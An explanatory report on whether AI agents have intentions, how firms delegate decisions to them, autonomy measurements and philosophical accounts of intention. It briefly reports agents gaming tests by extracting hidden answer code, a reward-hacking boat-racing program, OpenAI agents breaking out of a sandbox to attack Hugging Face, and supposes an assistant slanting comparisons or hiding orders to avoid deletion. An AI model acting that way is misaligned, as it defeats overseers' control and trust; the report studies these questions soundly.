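# Treating AI systems as agents with intentions of their own, and the social risks of letting them decide

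## What the question is and the terms it needs

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), a person gave a system a question or a photograph, the system returned text or a score, and the person decided what to do about it. Many of the systems that companies sell in 2026 also act. They send messages, change files, run programs and place orders, and some do so for hours at a stretch. People, firms and governments have begun to hand decisions to such systems, and often speak of them as things that want, decide and refuse. Philosophers dispute whether that way of speaking is ever literally true, but it has practical consequences whether or not it is.

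An invented firm makes garden furniture and buys timber, screws and varnish every week. It installs an AI purchasing assistant. At first the assistant drafts orders from the stock list, and a clerk corrects and sends them. A few months later it also recommends suppliers, with a price comparison and a paragraph of reasons, and the busy purchasing manager usually takes the top name. Then the firm gives the assistant a budget of £20,000 a month and a login to the ordering system, so its orders go out unless somebody stops them. Finally the owners set up a separate company and leave the assistant to run it. That company buys timber for itself, keeps what it earns and spends it on more timber, and no particular purchase is made because a person wanted it.

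The software could be the same at all four stages. Between drafting and buying, the firm changed a set of permissions; the last step took some paperwork at a company registry. So it helps to ask four questions about the assistant and to answer each separately:

1. Is it an agent, in the sense of having intentions?
2. Do people treat it as one?
3. What may it decide?
4. What legal standing does it have?

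An intention here means a commitment to an outcome or course of action that guides later planning and conduct, unlike a mere effect or wish. If the assistant keeps buying from one sawmill because that sawmill's price list loads first, the benefit to the sawmill is an effect. If the assistant had settled on the sawmill and arranged its later steps to keep the account open, it would be much closer to intending, though how close depends on one's theory of intention. The second question concerns the attribution of agency, which is people's habit of describing, explaining or treating a system as something that wants, decides and acts. The third concerns delegation, which means giving a system the authority to settle a matter, so that its output takes effect unless someone steps in. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the system settles the matter, which in the first three stages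 is the furniture firm. On the fourth question, lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings with inherent rights, from juristic persons such as companies, to which the law gives some rights and duties for practical reasons.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Instead of an assistant, the firm could use one line of code that orders 200 boxes of screws whenever stock falls below 40. That line would commit the firm's money month after month, but nobody would say it had intentions. Now suppose that the assistant, when it only recommended suppliers, really intended to keep one struggling sawmill in business and slanted its comparisons to help it. If the staff still saw the assistant as an elaborate spreadsheet, they would be treating an agent as a tool and would not think to look for the slant.

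People can also attribute intentions to a system that has no settled aims and little power to act. A clerk may give the order-drafting assistant a name and complain that it dislikes a certain supplier, though it cannot even send an email. Legal standing is separate from both intentions and the power to act. A company can own a warehouse and sue a customer without anyone first establishing that it has a mind. The assistant with the £20,000 budget can place orders but has no legal standing, and its orders bind the firm.

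Two general views of AI underlie disputes about such cases. On the amplifier picture, AI enlarges the effect of human purposes and capacities but adds no purposes of its own. If the assistant buys badly, the explanation is what its makers and users wanted or got wrong. On the agent picture, some AI systems choose and pursue aims in a way that no human's purpose fully explains. Understanding what such a system did requires asking what it was trying to do, as well as what the people around it wanted. There are serious arguments for the amplifier picture, and it fits most software well. Strictly, the two views disagree only about the first question, but a firm can hand over its purchasing before that question is answered.

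### How an AI agent works

The word "agent" is confusing because engineers use it for something much more modest than a system with intentions of its own. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition. Companies also differ: OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" (quoted in Lassiter and Bent), while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition requires a principal, someone the agent acts for. If the purchasing assistant started buying for itself, it would arguably stop being an agent in OpenAI's sense, even though many people would first be tempted to call it one at that point.

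In this report, an AI agent is a model that pursues an assigned goal over many steps by using tools. The model is a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to continue a text plausibly, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. By itself, it only produces text. According to *The Shadow Self* (2026), developers add a memory that stores context and external tools such as search engines, databases and calculators. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that containing a language model is not enough to make a program an agent. For example, a program that passes each incoming invoice through a model once to extract the total is not an agent.

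At the third stage, the purchasing assistant might work like this on a typical morning. A timer starts the program at six, and the program sends the model a text containing the goal ("keep eight weeks of timber in stock and stay within this month's budget"), a description of each available tool, and notes saved from earlier mornings. The model returns text that includes a request, in a fixed format, to look up the stock count. The surrounding software, which engineers call a scaffold, carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model's next outputs contain a request for prices from three sawmills, then a comparison, then an order. The loop ends when the model's output contains no further request, the allowed steps run out, or a person interrupts.

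Permissions determine which of those requests go through without a person's approval. The scaffold can let the assistant look up prices freely but hold every order over £500 until the manager approves it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, must by default approve each action manually, but they can switch to automatic approval. The furniture firm could likewise change its assistant's permissions to let it buy rather than only recommend, without improving the model.

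None of this settles whether the assistant intends anything. Its "goal" is a sentence that an employee typed. Researchers constantly use mental words for agents and do not always mean them literally. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for instance, describes agents with names like Ash and Mira that "believed" they had deleted a secret or "refused" an instruction. The paper includes a notice that these words refer only to observable behaviour and the agents' own reports, and that the names and pronouns imply nothing about personhood, but not every reader will have the notice in mind.

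"Autonomy" also has two meanings. Operational autonomy is the capacity to act for some time without human input, and an assistant that reorders timber all weekend has some. Self-government is stronger, and means setting or endorsing one's own ends. An assistant might be showing it if it decided that the firm ought to make less furniture and began buying less timber, though a misread instruction could produce the same orders. Engineers' scales of autonomy mostly grade the operational kind. One that *Agents of Chaos* borrows runs from L0 (none) to L5 (full). An L2 agent can carry out a well-defined sub-task alone. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. *Agents of Chaos* places its own agents below L3, because getting stuck and waiting does not count as handing over control.

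### How long agents work unaided

Anthropic has measured fairly directly how long Claude Code works before stopping, by timing each turn from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

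These numbers are modest and hard to interpret. A better model may finish the same job sooner, so progress can shorten a turn as well as lengthen it. The data come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that capability cannot be the whole cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product probably contributed. If so, operational autonomy depends partly on how much people allow.

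Much longer figures circulate, but they generally measure something else. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it evaluates. Its staff time skilled humans on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, run the AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human's time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best models had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR had added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure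 them well.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon does not carry over to ordinary jobs, because the test tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

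Early evidence from real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, which gives figures on the company's own researchers' use of agents. The news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) that the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers choose to hand over.

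So the agents still fail at more than half of such tasks, and for delegation that matters more than the trend. A firm that lets software spend its money will want a success rate much nearer 99% than 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reworked the companies' data for an 80% success rate and got task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. On METR's tests, by his reading, the best model's 80% figure had reached four hours by early 2026. His OpenAI number is rough, because he adjusted it in the agents' favour to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But METR's own cautions about its tidy tasks would lead one to expect lower figures from the companies' data.

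### Which parts of the shift are observable

Delegation can be observed, at least in programming. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for shared code, with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. In Claude Code, newer users let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they have not simply stopped watching. In a wider sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made those classifications, and the company often cannot see what happens downstream. In one cluster, agents were trading cryptocurrency for profit, which resembles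 buying within a budget, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

People still make the larger decisions inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an automated "research intern" that works under human direction, while people set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic and heard a similar account, in which research advances mainly with AI assistance and fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part, though they may soon grow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

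The amplifier picture fits most of this. It fits one detail in OpenAI's November figures slightly less well, because that detail suggests an AI system supplied ideas, though this is still far from having an aim. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers responsible for its initial training credited every central idea to people. Infobae reports that for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with identifying key insights.

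It is easy to find people who are confused about AI agents, but harder to count those who attribute agency to them. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what an agent could do and when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to type anything because they feared how far it might go. These users were uncertain about the agent's behaviour, which does not show that they thought it had a mind.

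The rest is more speculative. People still dispute whether any present system has intentions, and longer running times will not settle the question, since a thermostat can run for years. Showing that a system governs itself would require another kind of evidence. The company that buys timber for itself comes up mainly in arguments about what the law should allow. Forecasts that agents will soon complete work on their own that takes a person months or years extend a trend well beyond the tasks on which anyone has checked it.

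## The view that AI only amplifies human purposes

The view of AI as an amplifier predates AI agents and began as a plan for what to build. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby suggested that machines might amplify intelligence roughly as engines amplify muscle. Four years later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory later invented the computer mouse, published a research programme for "augmenting human intellect" with better tools, notations and training. But according to *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), Licklider himself admitted that people might stay in the loop more to serve the machines than to be served by them.

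The claim that technology is only ever an amplifier goes further than the hope of building amplifiers. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, made something close to that claim half a century later, after his own projects had disappointed him.

### Toyama's law of amplification

Toyama moved to Bangalore in 2004 to help lead a new Microsoft research centre. Over more than five years he directed or took part in over 50 projects that used digital technology to reduce poverty or improve schooling. *Putting Technology in Its Place* (Bergstein, 2015) reports that the team often could not repeat the early successes of its pilot projects. *Are we doomed by AI?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Toyama as saying that the vast majority "succeeded as research, but failed to have any real-world impact". He concluded that the obstacles were human, such as missing education, corrupt or dysfunctional organisations,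 and leaders who did not care about the people they served.

*Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011) argues that technology multiplies human intent and capacity but cannot substitute for either, a principle Toyama calls the law of amplification. He gives no equation, but invented numbers can show how multiplying differs from adding. Suppose two schools score 2 and 10 for how well they teach. If computers added 5 points to any school's score, the scores would become 7 and 15, and the gap would stay at 8. If computers tripled each score, the scores would become 6 and 30, and the gap would grow to 24. Under multiplication, a school that scored 0 would stay at 0, and a corrupt office would become more effective at corruption. Toyama cites Mark Warschauer's research on schools, which found that computers can help well-run schools but do nothing for struggling ones,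 or even harm them. The harm is hard to reconcile with strict multiplication, which should give a weak but well-meaning school a small benefit.

Toyama's main example is the telecentre, a room with internet-connected computers that governments, charities or companies set up in a poor village. Telecentres had some real successes. One in south India saved a farmer more than a hundred dollars by putting him on a video call with an expert who rescued his okra crop. Enthusiasts called for a telecentre in each of India's 640,000 villages. But most telecentres did not earn enough to cover their running costs of over $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well almost always had a devoted non-profit organisation or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

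Toyama explains the failures by differences in access, capacity and motivation. Organisers often put the telecentre in the busy upper-caste part of a village, where lower-caste villagers did not go. Educated young men could find their way around an internet written mostly in European languages, but many of their neighbours could not. Most customers preferred games and films to lessons or health advice, as office workers do after a long day. Even equal access would leave the differences in capacity and motivation in place. Toyama imagines giving an academic and a poor farmer the same computer and a day to raise money for charity, and expects the academic to raise far more.

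This is good evidence against the hope that computers can replace teachers and honest officials, although Toyama concedes that the research on telecentres was limited in rigour and scale. Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply to him, points out that most technology projects fail in Silicon Valley too, and that the successes are what count. The theory may also be circular, since it can explain any result if researchers recognise a "capable, motivated" manager only after seeing which telecentre survived.

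Toyama's fieldwork has a bigger limitation when applied to AI. It shows that technology does not supply good intent where people lack it, but the view that AI only amplifies human purposes also requires that technology never bring purposes of its own. The fieldwork did not seriously test that second claim, since it dealt with technology like a computer in a village hall in 2005.

### The defence today

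Toyama extended the law to AI in remarks reproduced in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Toyama* (2023). He said that ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, and that face recognition helps careful police officers and misleads sloppy ones. All his examples involve systems that a person operates directly. In his 2026 interview with Hindi, he set aside "rogue AI-type scenarios" and said that his greatest worry was people getting everything they want.

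Margaryan defends this view on philosophical grounds in her essay for the Oxford Internet Institute. She objects to calling AI a competitor or a collaborator because both words imply that machines have agency. On her account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct. She says that present machines cannot do this but offers little argument for the claim, which people who regard AI systems as agents would dispute.

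Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more empirical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. They argue that human control depends on how much power a system has, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and that a very capable system need not acquire much. This argument does not depend on a theory of mind. Organisations hand over power slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Factories, similarly, took nearly 40 years to become much more productive with electricity, because their owners first had to rearrange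 the buildings and the work.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not show that a technology is normal. This is logically right, since a system with aims of its own could also spread slowly. Slow adoption still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view more modestly, because it gives people time to notice problems and keep control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as runaway self-improvement by AI systems.

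Narayanan has since returned to something like Engelbart's position. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan argue that AI can develop in several directions, including augmenting workers and automating all human labour, and that researchers now put too much effort into automation. If they are right, whether AI amplifies human purposes depends partly on how companies choose to design their products.

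### Three claims and four systems

The amplifier picture is easier to test if one breaks it into claims that could turn out to be false:

1. The outcome follows the user's purpose.
2. If the purpose goes, the outcome goes too.
3. Responsibility for the outcome runs back to the user.

A spreadsheet easily fits the view that a tool only amplifies human purposes. If a clerk at a furniture firm sorts suppliers by price, the cheapest comes first, and if she sorts by delivery time, the fastest does. If she closes the file, nothing happens. A mistyped formula may lead the firm to buy far more varnish than anyone wanted, so the view has to allow for people's mistakes as well as their purposes. But the clerk, or whoever wrote the formula, is responsible for the mistake, and nobody attributes it to the spreadsheet's intentions.

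A recommender system, the software that chooses the next video or post on a social network, serves several people at once. A viewer wants ten minutes of distraction before bed, and the company wants her to keep watching. If she is still there at one in the morning, the system has served the company's purpose rather than hers. It may also keep serving that purpose after she has had enough, because the next video starts whether or not she wants it. But the feed would change if the company stopped optimising for viewing time, so the view that AI only amplifies human purposes still holds if "the user" includes the company. People also make many choices in building the system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that such systems can still involve around a million lines of code, much of which programmers write by hand.

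Responsibility for harms from recommender systems is harder to trace than responsibility for a car crash, where investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault. Researchers still disagree about which social ills these systems cause, and Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one reason regulators have been slow to act. A harm may well result from a company's decision even if nobody can prove it.

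When an AI agent runs for a long time, its instruction can outlast the purpose behind it. The purchasing assistant with £20,000 a month follows its typed goal in the sense that timber arrives, though no person chose most of the steps. If the firm stops making benches in March and nobody changes the goal, the assistant will keep buying timber, because a timer still starts the program every morning. This does little to support the agent picture, since a standing order at a bank can also outlive the wish behind it, and deleting the instruction would stop the purchases. The amplifier picture would be much harder to defend if the assistant found a way to keep buying after the instruction was deleted, or hid its orders so that nobody would delete it. As for responsibility, the firm granted the permissions, but another company trained the model, and neither may have foreseen a particular order.

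**A chatbot asked for advice** has almost no power to act, but in one respect it is the most difficult case, because people often ask for advice before they have decided what they want. If the purchasing manager knows that she wants a firm but friendly letter to a late supplier, the chatbot's draft can serve that purpose well or badly. But if she is undecided, she has no settled purpose for the outcome to follow, and the conversation may help to create one. Comparing the outcome with and without her purpose assumes that she had one before the conversation began.

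### Whether AI carries intentions or supplies them

In *Intention Is All You Need*, Sarkar (2024) argues that AI "supplies intention" and that it pulls different people's work towards the same few results, an effect he calls mechanised convergence. He is replying to advocates of AI programming tools, who sometimes suggest that people need only say what they intend and the machine will do the rest.

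He cites several experiments in support. Doshi and Hauser (2023) had 293 people write short stories, and those who saw even one AI-generated idea wrote stories closer to their group's average. In a study of 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), most of those with access to ChatGPT kept about 90% of its wording in the work they submitted, and their ideas varied less than those of colleagues without it. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss of variety, and their participants also felt less responsible for ideas they had produced with ChatGPT. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write with a language model that favoured a particular opinion. Their writing shifted towards that opinion, and so did their own views in a survey afterwards.

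Some of these experiments challenge the amplifier view more than others. The model in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues leaned the way the researchers wanted, so a defender of the view can say that it amplified a human purpose, though not the writer's, which is roughly how propaganda works. The narrowing of stories and business ideas is harder to reconcile with the view, because presumably nobody wanted it. Sarkar traces it to the training data, the developers' biases and a statistical method that treats variety as noise.

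None of this amounts to an intention, because a system can consistently pull outcomes in one direction without intending to, just as a car with badly aligned wheels pulls to the left. Sarkar has good evidence that outcomes do not simply follow users' purposes, but this evidence falls well short of showing that the system has purposes of its own. He also says that the pull is an aggregate tendency that a person may hardly notice, and that the AI may well feel like a passive translator in a single exchange.

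Researchers commonly define a safe AI system as one that does what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is not enough, because a system that people rely on becomes one of the causes of what they intend. For example, an assistant might learn from a woman's reactions whether to suggest reading or gardening in the evening. The first few evenings of reading happen to go well, so it suggests reading more often. She reads more and comes to prefer it, which confirms the assistant's estimate. Every suggestion was honest and suited her at the time, but after a year she no longer considers gardening, and this happened without the assistant seeking power over her.

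To study the mechanism, the paper simulates simple agents that learn from rewards and recommend actions. When those agents could affect the simulated humans' values, they changed those values drastically, even though their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. The paper is openly conceptual and uses toy environments, so the simulations show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in real people. The paper proposes making the preservation of human agency a separate goal for AI systems. It also proposes that AI systems increasingly judge whether agency is being preserved, which seems at odds with keeping people in charge.

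Defenders can reply that people have always formed their wishes under the influence of friends, advertisers and books. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the influence to have limits. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. But that prediction could come true even if AI influenced people a great deal, because a person can change her answer in an opinion survey without giving anything up, and can acquire new aims without acting against her interests.

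The comparison with older influences is fair, but it is a problem for the law of amplification, which holds that people bring their intent to the technology. Toyama's 2011 paper cites evidence that cable television helped to empower rural women in India, and that programmes with urban values changed attitudes in villages. In such cases the technology, or the people broadcasting through it, changed the intent it was supposed to amplify. Margaryan warns that people may come to depend on the logic that their tools encode, and Toyama told Hindi that people lose something when ChatGPT writes first drafts that they ought to write themselves. Toyama ends his 2011 paper by asking, among other things, whether the notion of amplification needs adjusting. A more defensible version would be that AI adds no aims of its own but can change the people whose aims it serves.

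### Harari's claim that AI is an agent

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Nexus* did much to popularise the view of AI as an agent, would reject even that version. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, whereas AI can make decisions and create ideas by itself, so it is an agent, not a tool. In an interview with the magazine Morning Calm (2025), he classed everything from Stone Age implements to the atomic bomb as mere tools.

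Harari's argument about decisions depends on an ambiguity about what makes something an agent. The line of code that reorders screws also acts without human approval, as did the automated trading programs that may have contributed to the Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in 2010. If operational autonomy is enough to make something an agent, AI was not the first technology to qualify. If an agent must have intentions, Harari needs to show that AI has them, and selecting one option over another does not show that.

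His contrast with the printing press is more telling. A press multiplies a text that someone has already written. When a priest asks a chatbot for a new commentary on the Book of Job, his purpose explains why the commentary exists but little of its content, which may surprise both him and the developers. A defender can answer that the content derives from millions of human texts. That is true, but it gives up the idea that the machine enlarges what its user already had. Even so, surprising content does not show that the machine has an aim of its own. A chess program can find a move that its programmer would never have considered without wanting anything, even to win.

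In her essay answering Harari, Margaryan also objects on political grounds. She thinks that describing machines as agents takes agency away from individuals and in practice gives it to whoever designs and controls the machines. But Harari regards AI systems as agents and still worries about who controls them. In the IMF's *Cafe Economics* (2024), he warns that a few countries could monopolise the power of AI and exploit the rest.

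### What each picture implies about catastrophe

If AI only amplifies human purposes, the danger lies in people who are malicious, careless or too powerful. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password, as an example of malice. A marketer and a thief can send a model the same request for a persuasive email, so training the model to refuse will not help much. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of carelessness is Cruise, which deployed its self-driving cars more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence. They think that this is largely why Cruise fell behind. They want regulation to make companies bear the cost when customers cannot see how unsafe a product is.

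They worry most about inequality, surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power, and see AI as "merely serving as an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society". On this view, remedies have to target people and institutions. Toyama likewise wants law, culture and social norms to change the human forces behind the technology. Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, calls for strong antitrust enforcement, adequate taxes on profits and corporate duties that extend beyond majority shareholders, none of which is specific to AI.

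The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economics but thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI slowly, so the history of electricity offers little reassurance about misuse. But they argue that limits on release burden toolmakers for other people's crimes and gain at most a few months before freely downloadable models catch up. They would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology and paying experts to find security flaws in hospital and school systems. They admit that the American government is not very good at this kind of work.

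The agent picture adds the possibility of a serious harm that nobody intended or ordered. The two pictures can lead to opposite policies. Letting only a few closely supervised organisations build the most capable models makes sense if the main danger is a system that escapes everyone's control, but it increases the danger if the main threat is human power. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this conflict and do not think that a compromise will remove it.

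They accept that AI systems can do things nobody wanted. In one well-known case, a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same targets endlessly instead of finishing the race. But they call the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour speculative, meaning that it may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before it gets control of anything important. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly, for example, would soon be sent back for more work. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over control early may be greater.

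They also assume that a system cannot do much damage while people are still testing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face as an accident, which is compatible with the amplifier picture. But the agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and nobody had decided to trust them with another company's computers.

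## What it would take for an AI system to have intentions of its own

Calling the Hugging Face attack an accident assumes that the agents did not intend it. Whether they could have intended it depends on what an intention is, which philosophers have debated since at least the 1950s, mostly with people in mind. More recently, computer scientists have written definitions that an experimenter can apply to software. Some of these standards are much easier to meet than others.

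### Four accounts of intention

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "why?" applies. A man who is asked why he is pumping water and answers "to fill the tank" gives a reason, whereas one who says he jumped because a slamming door startled him gives only a cause. The question does not apply if the person answers "I didn't know I was doing that". Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves do it.

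To have intentions of its own, a machine would need more than the ability to give reasons. If the manager of a furniture firm asks an AI purchasing assistant why it keeps buying from one sawmill, it may well reply that the sawmill delivers on time. But the assistant might justify an order that a clerk had placed just as fluently. Its reply is weak evidence until somebody shows that punctual delivery guided its orders.

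The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause the action. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa gives the example of taking coffee from a cupboard because one wants a cup and believes there is coffee inside. The desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) retells an old example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. His plan caused the death, but he did not intentionally cause it. For a machine to act intentionally in Davidson's sense, it would need internal states that represent the world and a goal, and those states would have to produce its behaviour because of what they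 represent.

Michael Bratman, writing in the 1980s, thought this left out planning. Suppose the purchasing manager intends to visit a supplier in Leeds on Friday. She does not reconsider the trip every morning, she starts looking up trains, and she turns down a Friday lunch in London. Her intention persists, leads her to work out how to get there, and rules out conflicting plans, which a mere desire to see Leeds would not do. The assistant's saved notes could play much of this role. The assistant would have something like a commitment if a note to keep the sawmill's account open shaped later orders until there was a good reason to drop it, but not if the model reread the note each morning and ordered as it would have done anyway. Programmers have built "belief-desire-intention" systems that represent intention explicitly, but as Ward and colleagues point out, such frameworks usually take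 the notion for granted, so they do not help anyone find intentions in a trained model.

Daniel Dennett's account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy, because it sets no requirements for the machine's internal workings. One can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, which Dennett called the intentional stance. In a passage that Popa quotes, Dennett holds that "any system whose performance can be thus predicted and explained is an intentional system". The stance adds little for a thermostat, whose wiring is simple, but it saves a chess computer's opponent a great deal of work, because the opponent can expect a good move without tracing the circuits. Critics object that this shows only that a machine behaves as if it had intentions. Dennett replied that the stance picks up real patterns in behaviour that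 somebody who followed only the circuits would miss.

### A causal test for agents

Accidentally useful things are a problem for any test of agency based only on behaviour. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may reduce the flow of water as effectively as a valve. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for acting, if their actions influenced the world differently. This excludes the rock, which would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

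Their worked example has a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9, and in the left-hand square if not. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

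and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will start choosing left. It should also choose left if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25, because choosing left is then the better way to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done equally well at first, and would have carried on turning right.

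In symbols, let $\tilde{D}$ be the mouse's decision rule and $\tilde{X}$ the way its choice affects its position. With everything else fixed, the decision rule responds to the ice if there are two settings of $\tilde{X}$ for which

$$P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{X} = \tilde{x})) \neq P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{X} = \tilde{x}'))$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value rather than merely observing it. A further step separates ends from means. If the experimenter arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a means.

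Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results during training. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because it no longer learns. This fits the amplifier picture quite well, since much of a simple system's apparent purpose comes from whoever made it.

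Language models are harder to classify. A developer normally freezes the model before selling it, but the model can still respond to new information. If the purchasing assistant reads that the "order" button now cancels orders and stops pressing it, it has adapted without retraining. One could call this a new policy, or the old policy applied to new text. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes, so the definition alone is not enough to classify the model.

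### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

Adapting to changes shows that a system has a goal, but not which of its effects it intends. Ward and colleagues say that an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. For example, if Alice's plants were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

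Suppose that having timber in stock adds 10 to the purchasing assistant's score and placing an order subtracts 3. Ordering scores 7 and doing nothing scores 0. If the timber were going to arrive anyway, doing nothing would score 10, which is at least as good as the 7 for ordering, so the assistant intends to get timber into stock. The order also brings the sawmill a profit. If that profit were guaranteed instead of the timber, doing nothing would still score 0 and the assistant would still order, so the profit is a side effect.

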